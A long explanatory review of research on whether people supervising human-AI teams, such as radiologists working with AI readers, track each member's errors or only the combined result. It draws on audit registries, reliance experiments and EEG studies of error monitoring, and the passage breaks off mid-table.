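# Do human overseers of human-AI teams track each member's errors or only the joint result?

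## What is the difference between monitoring individual contributions and monitoring joint output?

A human-AI team is at least one person and one AI system whose work goes into a shared result, such as a diagnosis, a merged code change or a loan decision. Usually someone is responsible for that result, and they can check the team's work by inspecting the result itself or by inspecting what each member did before the work was combined. Checking members separately takes more time and better records. The evidence on whether supervisors do this is patchier than the amount of talk about "human oversight" would suggest.

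Take a hospital where an AI system reads each head CT scan and marks it as showing a bleed or no bleed. A radiologist looks at the scan and the AI's reading, confirms or changes the reading, and signs a report with the final diagnosis. A quality lead supervises the pair but reads no scans herself.

Suppose she checks only final diagnoses. For some patients, a later scan or an operation settles whether there was a bleed, and she compares that with the report. She learns how often the pair is wrong, whether it is wrong more often than last year, and whether it tends to miss bleeds or to report bleeds that are not there, but not which of the two made the error. If she can also see the AI's first reading and what the radiologist did with it, she can sort the results into four kinds instead of two, according to whether the AI's reading was right and whether the final diagnosis was right.

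| AI's first reading | Radiologist's action | What she learns from the final diagnosis alone | What she learns from both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confirms it | The diagnosis was right | Both members were right |
| Wrong | Changes it | The diagnosis was right | The AI erred and the radiologist caught it |
| Right | Changes it | The diagnosis was wrong | The radiologist overruled a correct reading |
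| Wrong | Confirms it | The diagnosis was wrong | The AI erred and the radiologist let it stand |

When the radiologist corrects the AI's wrong reading, the AI's mistake does not appear in the final diagnosis. This is a *masked error*, an error by one member that does not show in the team's result because another member corrected or offset it. How much masked errors can distort a supervisor's assessment depends on how often each member errs and how often the other catches the error.

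Even when the quality lead sees both steps, a confirmation doesn't show whether the radiologist read the scan carefully or just clicked. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper about paying people who work with an AI assistant, builds its model on this ambiguity. It treats submitting the AI's answer unchanged as the laziest strategy available to the worker, and that answer is correct whenever the AI is right. To tell the difference, the quality lead would need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's reading, which nobody in the hospital described here writes down.

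In practice, supervisors of such pairs work with different mixtures of this information. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* describe a registry to which hospitals submit their AI results and the text of their radiologists' reports. The hospitals get back the rate at which the two agree, alongside a national benchmark. A large language model extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, and the registry uses this finding as "surrogate ground truth". If the AI and the radiologist both missed the same bleed, the registry would therefore count the case as agreement. Under the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024), hospitals submit only reports with final status, so the registry would have no earlier drafts to compare. The registry reveals disagreement between the members, which a list of final diagnoses does not, but disagreement alone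 does not show which member was wrong.

A British teleradiology company used a different approach. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, thirty radiologists each looked at the original scan before seeing the original report and the image the AI had produced. None of them audited their own reports. Because the auditors had already read the scan, they could judge the report and the AI's output separately against their own reading. The weakness is that only one auditor assessed each case, so nobody could catch that auditor's mistakes.

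### The terms

An *overseer* is a person answerable for the team's work who can inspect, correct or stop it. An *outside overseer* does none of the team's task work, such as the quality lead, an auditor, or a manager who never handles cases. An *individual contribution* is what one member, human or AI, did or decided before the work was combined, such as the AI's first reading or the radiologist's decision to change it. The *joint output* is the combined result, which here is the signed diagnosis.

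A *trace* is the time-ordered record of the team members' messages and actions. For example, it might show that the AI posted a result, then the radiologist opened the scan and signed. A *contribution record* is a trace that ties each proposal, decision, error and correction to the member who made it. If the radiologist overruled a correct reading, the quality lead could look that up in a contribution record, whereas with an ordinary trace she might be able to work it out with patience.

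These definitions are narrower than general usage. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) reviews earlier scholarship and notes that definitions of human-AI teaming are inconsistent across communities and fields of application. In some studies, a "team" is a person who accepts or rejects a program's advice, and in others it is a person and a program that divide the work. Both fit the definition here, but an overseer would have quite different things to look at in each.

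The distinction between individual and joint results comes from research on people. Loehr, Kourtis and colleagues (2013), in *Monitoring Individual and Joint Action Outcomes in Duet Music Performance*, had pairs of pianists play duets in which each player supplied two notes of every four-note chord. Software occasionally changed the pitch that one player's key produced. Some changes kept the chord's harmony the same and affected only that player's part, while others changed the harmony and therefore the joint result. The experimenters recorded both players' brain activity to test whether a pianist responds to the partner's part, to the shared harmony or to both.

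The duet also shows why a supervisor cannot simply add up the parts. As Loehr and colleagues point out, the same note from one musician belongs to different harmonies depending on what the other musician is playing. Joint output has properties of its own, and someone who scored only individual contributions could overlook a failure that lies in how they fit together. This is the best reason for looking at the joint output even where excellent records of each member exist. (The more obvious reason is that the patient is treated on the final diagnosis and has no interest in who got it right first.)

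### Noticing an error, finding its cause and assigning blame

Catching a mistake made by a team may involve three acts, each of which can happen without the others. The overseer notices that something went wrong. She works out which member's action caused the bad result, which is called *error attribution*. She, or someone above her, also judges who deserves blame or credit, which is called *responsibility attribution*.

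People who read a dashboard can often see that something has changed but not what caused it. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes reports that show a hospital when its AI and its radiologists have begun to disagree more often. To find out why, someone at the hospital has to extract the cases, link them to patients and physicians in the hospital's own systems, and investigate. The software or the scanner may have changed, or the radiologists may have become more careful, in which case the increase reflects an improvement.

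An overseer who knows which errors each member made may still be unsure whose error affected the joint result, and more data does not always help. Suppose the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist confirms its reading. The AI's error caused hers only if she would have seen the bleed without that reading, and the overseer cannot settle that from a record of what happened.

Institutions often have to assign responsibility without knowing which team member caused the harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined bank whose lending team, one employee and one AI model, has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, and the vendor says the model only made recommendations. The compliance unit cannot find a single action that caused the harm,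 but the bank must still decide who is responsible. The researchers gave online participants scenarios of this kind with no clue to the cause. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human. Some imagined themselves in the team and others judged it from outside, but none was supervising a real team.

Blame can also shift while the human's error stays the same. Researchers at Brown University asked members of the public to act as jurors in a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers varied only what participants heard about AI. One group heard nothing about it, and the other four differed in whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants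 learned its error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to find the radiologist culpable if the AI had detected the abnormality, and that information about the AI's error rates softened that judgement. Jurors stand outside the team, as the quality lead does, but they see only one case, after the harm, and cannot correct anything. Their verdicts are evidence about how people assign responsibility, but little evidence about whether an overseer would have noticed the error.

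### Three positions from which a person can monitor

A *working member*, such as the radiologist or a pianist in a duet, does part of the task. A *person directing AI agents*, usually a software developer who has agents write code, gives tasks to one or more AI systems that carry them out over several steps, then reviews the results. An *outside overseer* neither does the task nor assigns its parts.

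*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between a "task layer", where people and AI do the work, and an "oversight layer", where people monitor that work and intervene. Its example is also the detection of bleeding on head CT. The radiologist who uses the AI tool belongs to the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, meaning a change in the AI's performance over time. The paper describes the layers as containing roles rather than kinds of people, and one person may fill several roles. A radiologist who overrides a wrong AI reading is doing the task and overseeing the AI at the same time, but she is not an outside overseer.

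Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer's position matters because it affects all three.

People working together get much of their information about each other simply by doing the task. In *Joint Action*, a review of how people coordinate, Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) give the example of two people carrying a sofa, who can each feel through it what the other is doing. They define their subject as adults acting together in real time in a shared physical space. A quality lead who reads a report at the end of the month gets no comparable information. If experiments show that a pianist's brain registers a partner's wrong note, they establish that people can track a partner under those conditions, but not that managers track the members of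 their teams.

People who direct agents know what they asked for and can usually test what they get, but they tend to have trouble detecting defects and interpreting evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants oversaw AI agents that produced code. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks while their success at finding defects varied considerably, so judging them by how busy or confident they were would have been misleading.

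An outside overseer depends on the records the organisation has kept, and usually sees them late. But she sees hundreds of cases while the radiologist sees one at a time, so she may notice a slow change in the AI's misses that nobody doing the work can see. Her own reading also isn't under review, which should make it easier for her to conclude that the human was at fault. A working member, however, may notice a single slip that no outsider could see. Findings about one kind of overseer therefore don't transfer to the other. When an outside overseer fails to track individual errors, she may have been inattentive, or nobody may have given her the means to track them.

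### Why the choice matters

The remedy depends on who erred, which can't be determined from the final diagnoses alone. If the pair's wrong diagnoses come mainly from the radiologist overruling correct AI readings, a better model will not help much, and the hospital should look at training or at how the software presents its results. If they come mainly from AI misses that the radiologist accepts, the hospital may need to change the model, the radiologist's workload or both.

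A member can also get worse without the team getting worse, at least for a time. After an update, the AI may miss more bleeds, but the final diagnoses stay as accurate as before if the radiologist catches the extra misses. They get worse only when she fails to, perhaps on a busy night. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review with guidelines for sonographers, recommends periodic audits of the AI's performance and of how often and where people reject its output, neither of which can be determined from final reports alone.

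Monitoring only joint output can also be unfair, because a radiologist who corrects many wrong AI readings may have the same record of final diagnoses as one who approves many correct ones. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review of research on such teams, expects AI to leave organisations with fewer managers, each overseeing more people, and argues that they will need new ways to assess team members fairly. The sonographers' guidelines add a legal reason to record what the AI contributed, because the record makes it clearer afterwards who did what. The mock-jury research suggests that this clarity will not always favour the human.

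Few studies examine outside overseers directly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines developers who use software agents, finds "significant empirical gaps" in research on human oversight generally, because most of it consists of either controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks or work on concepts and frameworks. The teleradiology audit involved thirty outside overseers, but it was designed to assess the software rather than the auditors' attention. Whether overseers track each member's errors must therefore be inferred from related studies, most of them about people who play, work or code alongside the partner they are watching.

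## What can an overseer learn from the joint output alone?

A quality lead who checks only the final diagnoses made by a radiologist working with an AI learns how often the pair is wrong. That error rate depends on how accurate the AI is and on what the radiologist does with its readings, so very different pairs can have the same rate.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of scans it reads correctly. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that the radiologist corrects, and *o* the share of its correct readings that she spoils by changing them. A final diagnosis can be wrong because the AI erred and she let the error stand, which happens in (1 − a)(1 − c) of cases, or because the AI was right and she overruled it, which happens in a·o of cases. The joint error rate is the sum of the two:

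E = (1 − a)(1 − c) + a·o

The overseer observes only E, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns. For example, Team A's AI might be right 90% of the time, with a radiologist who corrects half of its errors and makes 2% of its correct readings wrong. If Team B's AI is right 93.2% of the time and its radiologist changes nothing, both teams have the same E.

| Per 1,000 scans | Team A | Team B |
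|---|---|---|
| AI readings that are wrong | 100 | 68 |
| AI errors the radiologist corrects | 50 | 0 |
| Correct AI readings the radiologist spoils | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong final diagnoses if the AI loses ten points of accuracy | 116 | 168 |

Both teams err in 6.8% of cases. Team A's AI also makes 50 masked errors per 1,000 scans. If the quality lead judged each AI by its team's share of correct diagnoses, she would be right about Team B's AI but would overrate Team A's by 3.2 percentage points.

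The difference matters when conditions change. If each AI loses ten percentage points of accuracy, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, Team A's error rate rises to 11.6% and Team B's to 16.8%. In general, E rises by the drop in the AI's accuracy multiplied by (1 − c − o). This multiplier is 0.48 for Team A and 1 for Team B, where every additional AI error becomes a team error. It measures how much the team depends on the AI, and the overseer cannot calculate it from a single value of E. If the hospital instead ended the radiologist's review, Team A's error rate would rise to 10% and Team B's would stay the same.

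Few studies record everything the formula needs. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI had already marked. The researchers knew from pathology or two years of follow-up which breasts contained cancer. Their counts, which pool human and AI first readers, imply that the first reading was right 74.7% of the time, and that the second reader corrected 47.8% of the wrong readings and spoiled 5.2% of the right ones. The formula then gives a joint error rate of 17.1%, which matches the number of wrong final decisions. (The article also reports accuracies of 84.5% for the radiologists and 74.0% for the AI as first readers, which would lead one to expect a higher pooled figure, so these numbers are better as an illustration than as an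 estimate.)

E is limited because it gives every error equal weight. In the same counts, second readers corrected 49% of the false alarms but only 38% of the missed cancers, and they dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. An overseer who considers a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary recall would have to calculate the error rate separately for patients with and without cancer.

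### What the overseer would need to record

An overseer could tell Team A from Team B by comparing a log of the AI's first readings with the signed diagnoses. Team A's radiologist changes 68 readings in every 1,000, and Team B's changes none. But the number of changes reveals little about whether they were improvements. A hypothetical Team C has an AI as accurate as Team B's and a radiologist who corrects 34 of its errors but makes 34 correct readings wrong. Like Team A, it changes 68 readings and gets 68 diagnoses wrong, but its radiologist doesn't reduce the number of wrong diagnoses, whereas Team A's reduces it by 32.

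*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the AI's accuracy and the rate at which people follow its recommendations determine only a range for the team's accuracy. The range can be wide. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a radiologist changes 6.8% of its readings, the joint error rate could be as low as 3.2%, if every change corrects an error, or as high as 16.8%, if every change makes a correct reading wrong.

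The overseer therefore needs the AI's reading, the final diagnosis and the true answer for the same case. A random sample of cases is enough, but it has to be large, because she can estimate *c* only from the cases the AI got wrong. If she verifies 100 of Team A's scans, she will find about ten AI errors, and her estimate of *c* could easily be off by 30 percentage points. With 1,000 scans, the margin shrinks to about ten points. She also can't save work by verifying only the readings that the radiologist changed, because she would find the corrections and the spoiled readings but none of the AI errors that the radiologist confirmed.

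*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared a fracture-detection program with radiologists at a Budapest hospital who could consult it. Counted by patient, the program alone and the radiologists with access to it were both 96.5% accurate. Yet the program found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the program missed. Nobody had systematically recorded when a radiologist used the program, so a manager could not tell whether radiologists had rejected its correct advice on each of the 57 fractures or never looked at it. The difference matters because better training might help with rejected advice but would do little about advice that radiologists never looked at.

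Researchers who run experiments on AI advice have the same difficulty with their results. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, argue that researchers cannot diagnose failures of reliance from team accuracy, because a team can improve either when people accept more of the correct advice or when they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They favour sorting decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it, much as the quality lead would if she could see both steps.

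In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. When participants could see that the two sources agreed, they followed the AI more, whether or not it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time. If people follow such an AI ten percentage points more often regardless of its correctness, the joint error rate falls by five points, but they also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. An overseer who watched only the joint output would see the lower error rate but not the drop in mistakes caught.

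*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) contains the kind of breakdown that would alert an overseer, because it separates the items the AI got right from those it got wrong. Of 122 low-confidence items, the AI got 46 right. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right. The 5.3-point gain on the other items was not statistically significant.

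Even this breakdown can exaggerate the AI's influence, because people sometimes make the same mistake as the AI on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion in 51 consultations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them. In a comparison condition, where the AI made suggestions that physicians never saw, it was wrong in 47 consultations and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Without the comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like errors caused by the AI.

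A record of the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice would let an overseer detect over-reliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines as abandoning a correct initial decision for wrong advice. But when the initial decision and the advice agree, the overseer still cannot infer whether the person relied on the AI.

In all of these studies, people use an AI's advice on individual cases. The researchers are in the position of an outside overseer, but they know the true answers and have far better records than most managers do.

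### A high score without cooperation

The error formula fits a team in which one member reviews the other's answers. When the members act side by side, an overseer may also want to know whether they are working together. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Who is Helping Whom?* using Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook onion soup and serve it. Both players receive the same score, which the researchers call the task reward, based on the soups they deliver.

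The researchers propose a measure called *constructive interdependence*. They describe each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it has. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effect of one supplies a condition that the other requires, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. To count as constructive, the exchange must also contribute to the goal, so the onion has to end up in a finished soup. The exchange also must not be part of a loop, so the giver must not get the onion back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Without this last condition, two players could raise their team's score by passing an onion back and forth.

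Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with four existing kinds of AI agent designed to play with unfamiliar partners. The team's score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence (0.81) in a kitchen whose layout forced the players to cooperate, but only weakly (0.19) in one where either player could make and deliver soup alone.

One agent's teams scored higher on average in the optional kitchen than in the other, 76 against 57, even though they had fewer constructive interdependencies there, about 2 against 11. Human players in the optional kitchen often did something the agent could have built on, such as leaving an onion within its reach, but between 70% and 98% of these attempts failed, depending on the agent. The closest match to Teams A and B comes from games without humans, in which two of the agents each played with a copy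 of itself in the optional kitchen. Both pairs scored 120, but one had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other had 1.8.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that people may compensate for an idle or inflexible agent, so that a high team score hides the agent's weakness. This resembles a masked error, although the researchers counted exchanges, not mistakes. Low interdependence isn't necessarily a fault. Two cooks who each make their own soup may be doing what the kitchen needs. The result matters most to someone who chooses an agent for its scores in a setting where cooperation was optional and then uses it where cooperation is unavoidable. The students in the study worked as team members, and nobody acted as an overseer.

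### Changing one member on purpose

An overseer who sees only joint results can still learn about the members if she can change one of them and see how the joint result changes. Suppose Team A's quality lead knows from a separate test that the AI is right 90% of the time. She has the pair read a set of old scans with a version of the AI that is right 80% of the time, and the joint error rate rises from 6.8% to 11.6%. The joint error rate rose 4.8 points when the AI's rose 10, so 1 − c − o = 0.48. She can put this back into the formula to find that c = 0.5 and o = 0.02, without a log of individual cases. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that the radiologist treats a worse AI exactly as she treated the better one.

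Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment on this principle in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patient cases in a simulation of remote monitoring. Sometimes they worked without AI, and sometimes they saw the AI's predicted probability of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, or both. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and good performance meant high ratings for patients heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others. The AI's predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading, and the researchers compared performance across that range instead of averaging over it.

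According to the university, accurate predictions improved the nurses' performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100% worse. The researchers' own article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), gives slightly different ranges of 53% to 67% better and 96% to 120% worse, compared with the nurses' performance without AI assistance.

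These percentages must measure something other than the share of patients rated correctly, because a share cannot fall by more than 100%. The nurses' ratings may have been about twice as far from the right ones, or the nurses may have ended up more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. Neither account gives the formula, but both support the conclusion that, compared with working without AI, the most misleading predictions did more harm than the best predictions did good.

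Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have overstated how well they could make up for each other's errors. Morey and colleagues report that unaided nurses easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. But when nurses saw misleading predictions for those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. In the formula, *c* was far lower than the nurses' own skill would suggest. The annotations might have exposed a bad prediction, but they made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen.

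*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* was published in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), it proposes that organisations should, at minimum, evaluate people and AI together, and do so across the whole range from strong to weak AI performance. This is deliberate joint-output monitoring, most useful to an outside overseer who is still deciding whether to deploy a system. Such testing would be harder to justify on real patients. The study's participants, mostly undergraduates, were working members of the teams and rated concern without treating anyone.

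### The metering problem

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described a version of this problem in human teams. When two men lift heavy cargo into trucks together, someone who knows only the total weight they load in a day cannot work out how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz were interested in pay and effort. If nobody can measure a worker's *marginal product*, the amount by which output would change with a little more or less of his work, he can slack off while the others share the loss. Their solution was to measure inputs by having someone specialise in watching what each worker does. The watcher keeps whatever is left after paying the team, and so has a reason to watch carefully.

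An outside overseer who looks past the joint output and watches each member's behaviour can judge effort more easily when the team moves cargo than when it reads medical scans. An observer can see a man straining under a crate, but a radiologist who is studying a scan looks much like one whose mind is elsewhere. Effort is hardly a meaningful quantity for an AI, so the overseer has to look at its answers instead.

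*Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a response to Alchian and Demsetz, distinguishes two problems that people tend to confuse. Measuring a member's marginal product may be difficult in practice, or it may be fundamentally impossible because the members' work produces a synergy. The hospital faces both problems. Storing the AI's first readings makes measurement easier, but the value of a radiologist who catches half of the AI's errors still depends on how many errors the AI makes. She corrects 50 diagnoses per 1,000 when the AI is right 90% of the time and 100 when it is right 80% of the time, though her ability is the same. Even a complete record can't give a figure for her contribution that holds for every partner, although conventions such as the Shapley value can be used to divide the credit.

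### The case for watching only the joint output

There is still a reasonable argument for monitoring only the joint output, because the patient depends on the final diagnosis. Dane Morey, who led the nursing study, told Ohio State University that "the goal is not the best AI performance. It's the best team performance."

Separate scores are also a poor guide to how a team will do. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which discusses AI assistance for people who rate AI outputs, warns that "synergy is not the default". A manager who knows that the AI is right 90% of the time and that the radiologist, working alone, is right 88% of the time still has to measure the pair to find out whether together they beat 90%.

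Individual scores can also distort behaviour. If the hospital rewarded radiologists for the number of AI readings they changed, a radiologist could improve her score by changing correct readings, even though this would raise the joint error rate.

Tracking only the joint result saves some effort, but often not much. One error rate is easier to collect and explain than scores for every member. But to calculate any error rate, the overseer has to establish the truth, which may require an expert's second reading or months of follow-up. Once she has done that, keeping the AI's first reading beside it takes very little extra effort. The saving is larger when the contributions are long and tangled, as when a developer and several AI agents exchange thousands of messages that somebody would have to read.

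Joint output is most useful to an overseer when the team is stable, errors are common enough to count and the correct answers are known soon afterward, and least useful when one member is about to change. A hospital that plans to update its AI, or to double the number of scans each radiologist reads, needs to know whether it has Team A or Team B. It could not learn this even from years of joint error rates, because the rates would be identical for both teams.

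## Do people track a partner's errors separately, and does it matter if the partner is a machine?

To tell which member of a team makes the mistakes, an overseer has to see each member's work and notice the mistakes in it. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this, mostly by recording brain activity while two people, or a person and a machine, do a simple task together. Participants registered both their own errors and their partner's, whether the partner was a person or a machine. A machine partner sometimes changed the size of the brain response, but in most studies it made little difference to how people behaved afterwards.

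Almost all of these participants were team members doing part of the task, and they saw or heard each error as it happened.

### Measuring the response to an error

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages at the scalp. The response to a single error is too faint to pick out from the rest of the brain's activity, so researchers average the recordings from many errors and compare the result with the average for correct actions. This leaves a series of named peaks and dips in voltage; a "negativity" is a dip. The timings below come from *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017), a review of this research, and from the duet experiment by Loehr and colleagues.

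| Response | What precedes it | Approximate timing |
|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | The person's own wrong action | 80 milliseconds after the action |
| Error positivity | The person's own wrong action | 350 milliseconds after the action |
| Feedback-related negativity | Feedback that is worse than the person expected | 250 milliseconds after the feedback |
| P300 | Feedback or another event that matters to the task | 300 to 600 milliseconds after the event |
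| Observed-error negativity | Someone else's error | 230 to 250 milliseconds after the person sees it |
| Observed-error positivity | Someone else's error | 250 to 500 milliseconds after the person sees it |

The early and late responses seem to reflect different processes. The review describes experiments in which people's muscles began a wrong response but they did not press the button. These near-misses produced the error-related negativity but not the later error positivity, which most researchers associate with awareness of the error. The P300 is larger when an event matters more to the person. An early response without a later one may therefore mean that the person's brain detected something unexpected, but that it mattered little to them.

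Researchers can also measure behaviour. People tend to respond more slowly after they make an error, and often after they watch someone else make one. The second effect is called *observation-related post-error slowing*. It shows that a partner's error affected the observer's next response, but not that it improved that response.

### Wrong notes in a duet

The duet experiment by Loehr and colleagues is the clearest test of whether people can follow individual and joint results at the same time. Twelve pianists played in six pairs, four of which had never played together, and each pianist had memorised both halves of the duet. Software altered a note in eight chosen chords, changing each chord in a fifth of the performances. The pianists knew that they would sometimes hear wrong notes and had been told to keep playing. If either of them made a real mistake, the experimenters stopped the performance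 and had the pair repeat it later, so every wrong note in the data came from the software.

Altered notes produced a feedback-related negativity, a brain response, within 300 milliseconds. The response was about the same size whether the note was in the pianist's part or the partner's, and whether or not it changed the harmony.

The responses diverged between 400 and 600 milliseconds, when the P300 was larger for the pianist's own notes than for the partner's, and larger when the harmony changed than when it didn't. When the partner's wrong note left the harmony intact, the P300 did not differ reliably from zero.

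That last condition is the most relevant to oversight because it resembles an error that someone who checked only the joint output would miss. It isn't quite a masked error, since nobody corrected the note and anyone could hear it. The result might suggest that people notice a partner's harmless errors and then disregard them, but twelve pianists are too few to establish that, because a small response could have gone undetected. The analysis also found no sign that harmony mattered more for the partner's notes than for the pianist's own.

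The pianists' larger P300 to alterations that changed the harmony is unlikely to have been a reaction to odd-sounding chords or a larger change in pitch. Loehr and colleagues deliberately wrote slightly unusual chords into the score, so that these alterations made the harmony more conventional. These alterations also moved the pitch less, by 1.8 semitones on average, compared with 4.6 for those that left the harmony intact.

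Every change of harmony in the experiment began with one player's wrong note. The pianists could follow individual and joint results in parallel, but the experiment did not test whether they would notice an error that came only from how two correct parts fitted together.

The pianists' playing did not show what the electrodes picked up. On average, the next note came 722 milliseconds after a correct note and between 719 and 723 milliseconds after an altered one. The pianists had been instructed to play on, but someone who watched only their behaviour would have had no reason to think they had noticed anything.

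### Separate tasks and shared fault

Pianists have to attend to each other to stay together, but participants in Picton, Saunders and Jentzsch (2012) did not. As Loehr and colleagues describe the experiment, two people sat side by side and did independent reaction-time tasks at the same time, with feedback on both after every trial. Participants' own errors produced the error-related negativity, since they knew what their fingers had done. Their partner's errors produced a feedback-related negativity once the feedback revealed them. People therefore monitored a partner's results even when they did not have to coordinate.

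People may not monitor everyone's results equally. *The Social Situation Affects How We Process Feedback About Our Actions* (Czeszumski, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 experiment by Loehr and others in which the feedback-related negativity, a brain response to feedback, was strongest for a person's own mistakes, weaker for joint mistakes and weakest for the partner's. This suggests that people react less to a bad result when they share the fault than when they caused it alone.

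The pianists responded equally to both parts, at least at first, perhaps because they knew both by heart. Loehr and colleagues suggest that people monitor their own and a partner's results equally well if they can predict both equally well. In an earlier gambling experiment, in which nobody could predict the outcomes, participants responded more strongly to their own results than to another player's.

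The response also depends on what a partner's error means for the observer. Czeszumski and colleagues showed 26 pairs of students a striped pattern, followed by four others. One student had to find the pattern with the same angle, and the other had to find the one with the same stripe spacing. Both then saw a circle with one half for each person, green for right and red for wrong, and a letter showing whether they had won or lost money. In cooperative rounds, each student gained five cents if both were right, lost five cents if both were wrong, and got nothing if only one was right. In competitive rounds, a student who was right when the other was wrong took five cents from the other.

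The researchers recorded EEG from one student in each pair. The feedback-related negativity was stronger for losses than for wins in both kinds of round. In competition, a student could win because the partner made a mistake, and such a win produced a weaker negativity than a loss. The size of the response therefore partly reflects whether the result is bad for the person watching, so it can't be used as a simple count of the partner's errors. An overseer with nothing at stake might respond differently from a teammate who is about to lose money.

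### Supervising a machine

In theory, machines could be harder to monitor than people. Some psychologists think people follow another person's actions by mapping them onto movements they could make themselves. An AI system that posts a reading on a screen makes no movement, so an observer would have to detect its errors some other way. If the mapping were essential, people should respond much less to a machine's errors than to a person's.

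In *Human or not human?* (2019), participants supervised either a person or an automated system, which is closer to an outside overseer's position than the duet is. The person or system performed a version of the flanker task, reporting the direction of one arrow and ignoring the arrows beside it. Errors by either one produced an early negative response followed by a later positive one. The later response, which resembled the P300, was smaller when the system made the error.

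The smaller response might mean that a machine's errors mattered less to the participants, although the researchers had not clearly predicted it, and they called for replication. Responses to errors were also weaker when the task was difficult, whichever performer the participants supervised, and this may matter more in practice. Judging whether a scan shows a small bleed is much harder than seeing which way an arrow points, so a real AI's errors could easily produce a weaker response than the errors in the experiment did.

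An experiment with a robot found a difference in the opposite direction. *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring* (Czeszumski, Gert et al., 2021) analysed data from twelve people who each held one end of a frame with a tablet mounted on it, while another person or an industrial robot held the other end. The partners tilted the frame together to roll a virtual ball around a circular track, and software knocked the ball off course at irregular intervals. The brain response to these knocks was stronger with the robot, mainly between 230 and 270 milliseconds afterwards.

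People also played differently with the robot. The ball moved at 159 degrees per second, compared with 265 for human pairs, and stayed closer to the track. The researchers adjusted their analysis for the ball's speed and position, so these differences probably don't explain the stronger response. A bigger problem is that neither partner had made the error. Participants did not know about the knocks and, as Czeszumski and colleagues acknowledge, could have taken them for their own mistakes or their partner's. The experiment is evidence that people respond differently when something goes wrong and their partner is a robot, but not that they track the robot's errors separately.

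Czeszumski and colleagues also mention an experiment by Huberth and others in which pianists took turns with a human or a computer. A late P300-type response appeared only after the pianists' own actions. Like the duet, this suggests that whether an action is one's own may matter more than whether the partner is a person or a machine.

### A shared goal or a human partner?

In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether it matters that the partner is a machine and whether it matters that the partner's errors have bad consequences for the observer. They scanned 24 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Each participant took turns playing notes with a partner, shown on a screen as either a human hand or a mechanical piston pressing a button.

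In the shared-goal condition, the partner played the first note of a two-note melody and the participant played the second. The participant lost a point if the partner played a wrong note. In the individual-goal condition, each had a separate note to play, and the partner's mistakes didn't affect the participant's score. The partner was wrong half the time in every condition.

The researchers calculated slowing as the difference between reaction times after the partner's wrong notes and after its right ones, divided by the average of the two. With 10% slowing, someone who normally took half a second would take about 50 milliseconds longer after an error.

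| | Slowing after a human partner's errors | Slowing after a computer partner's errors |
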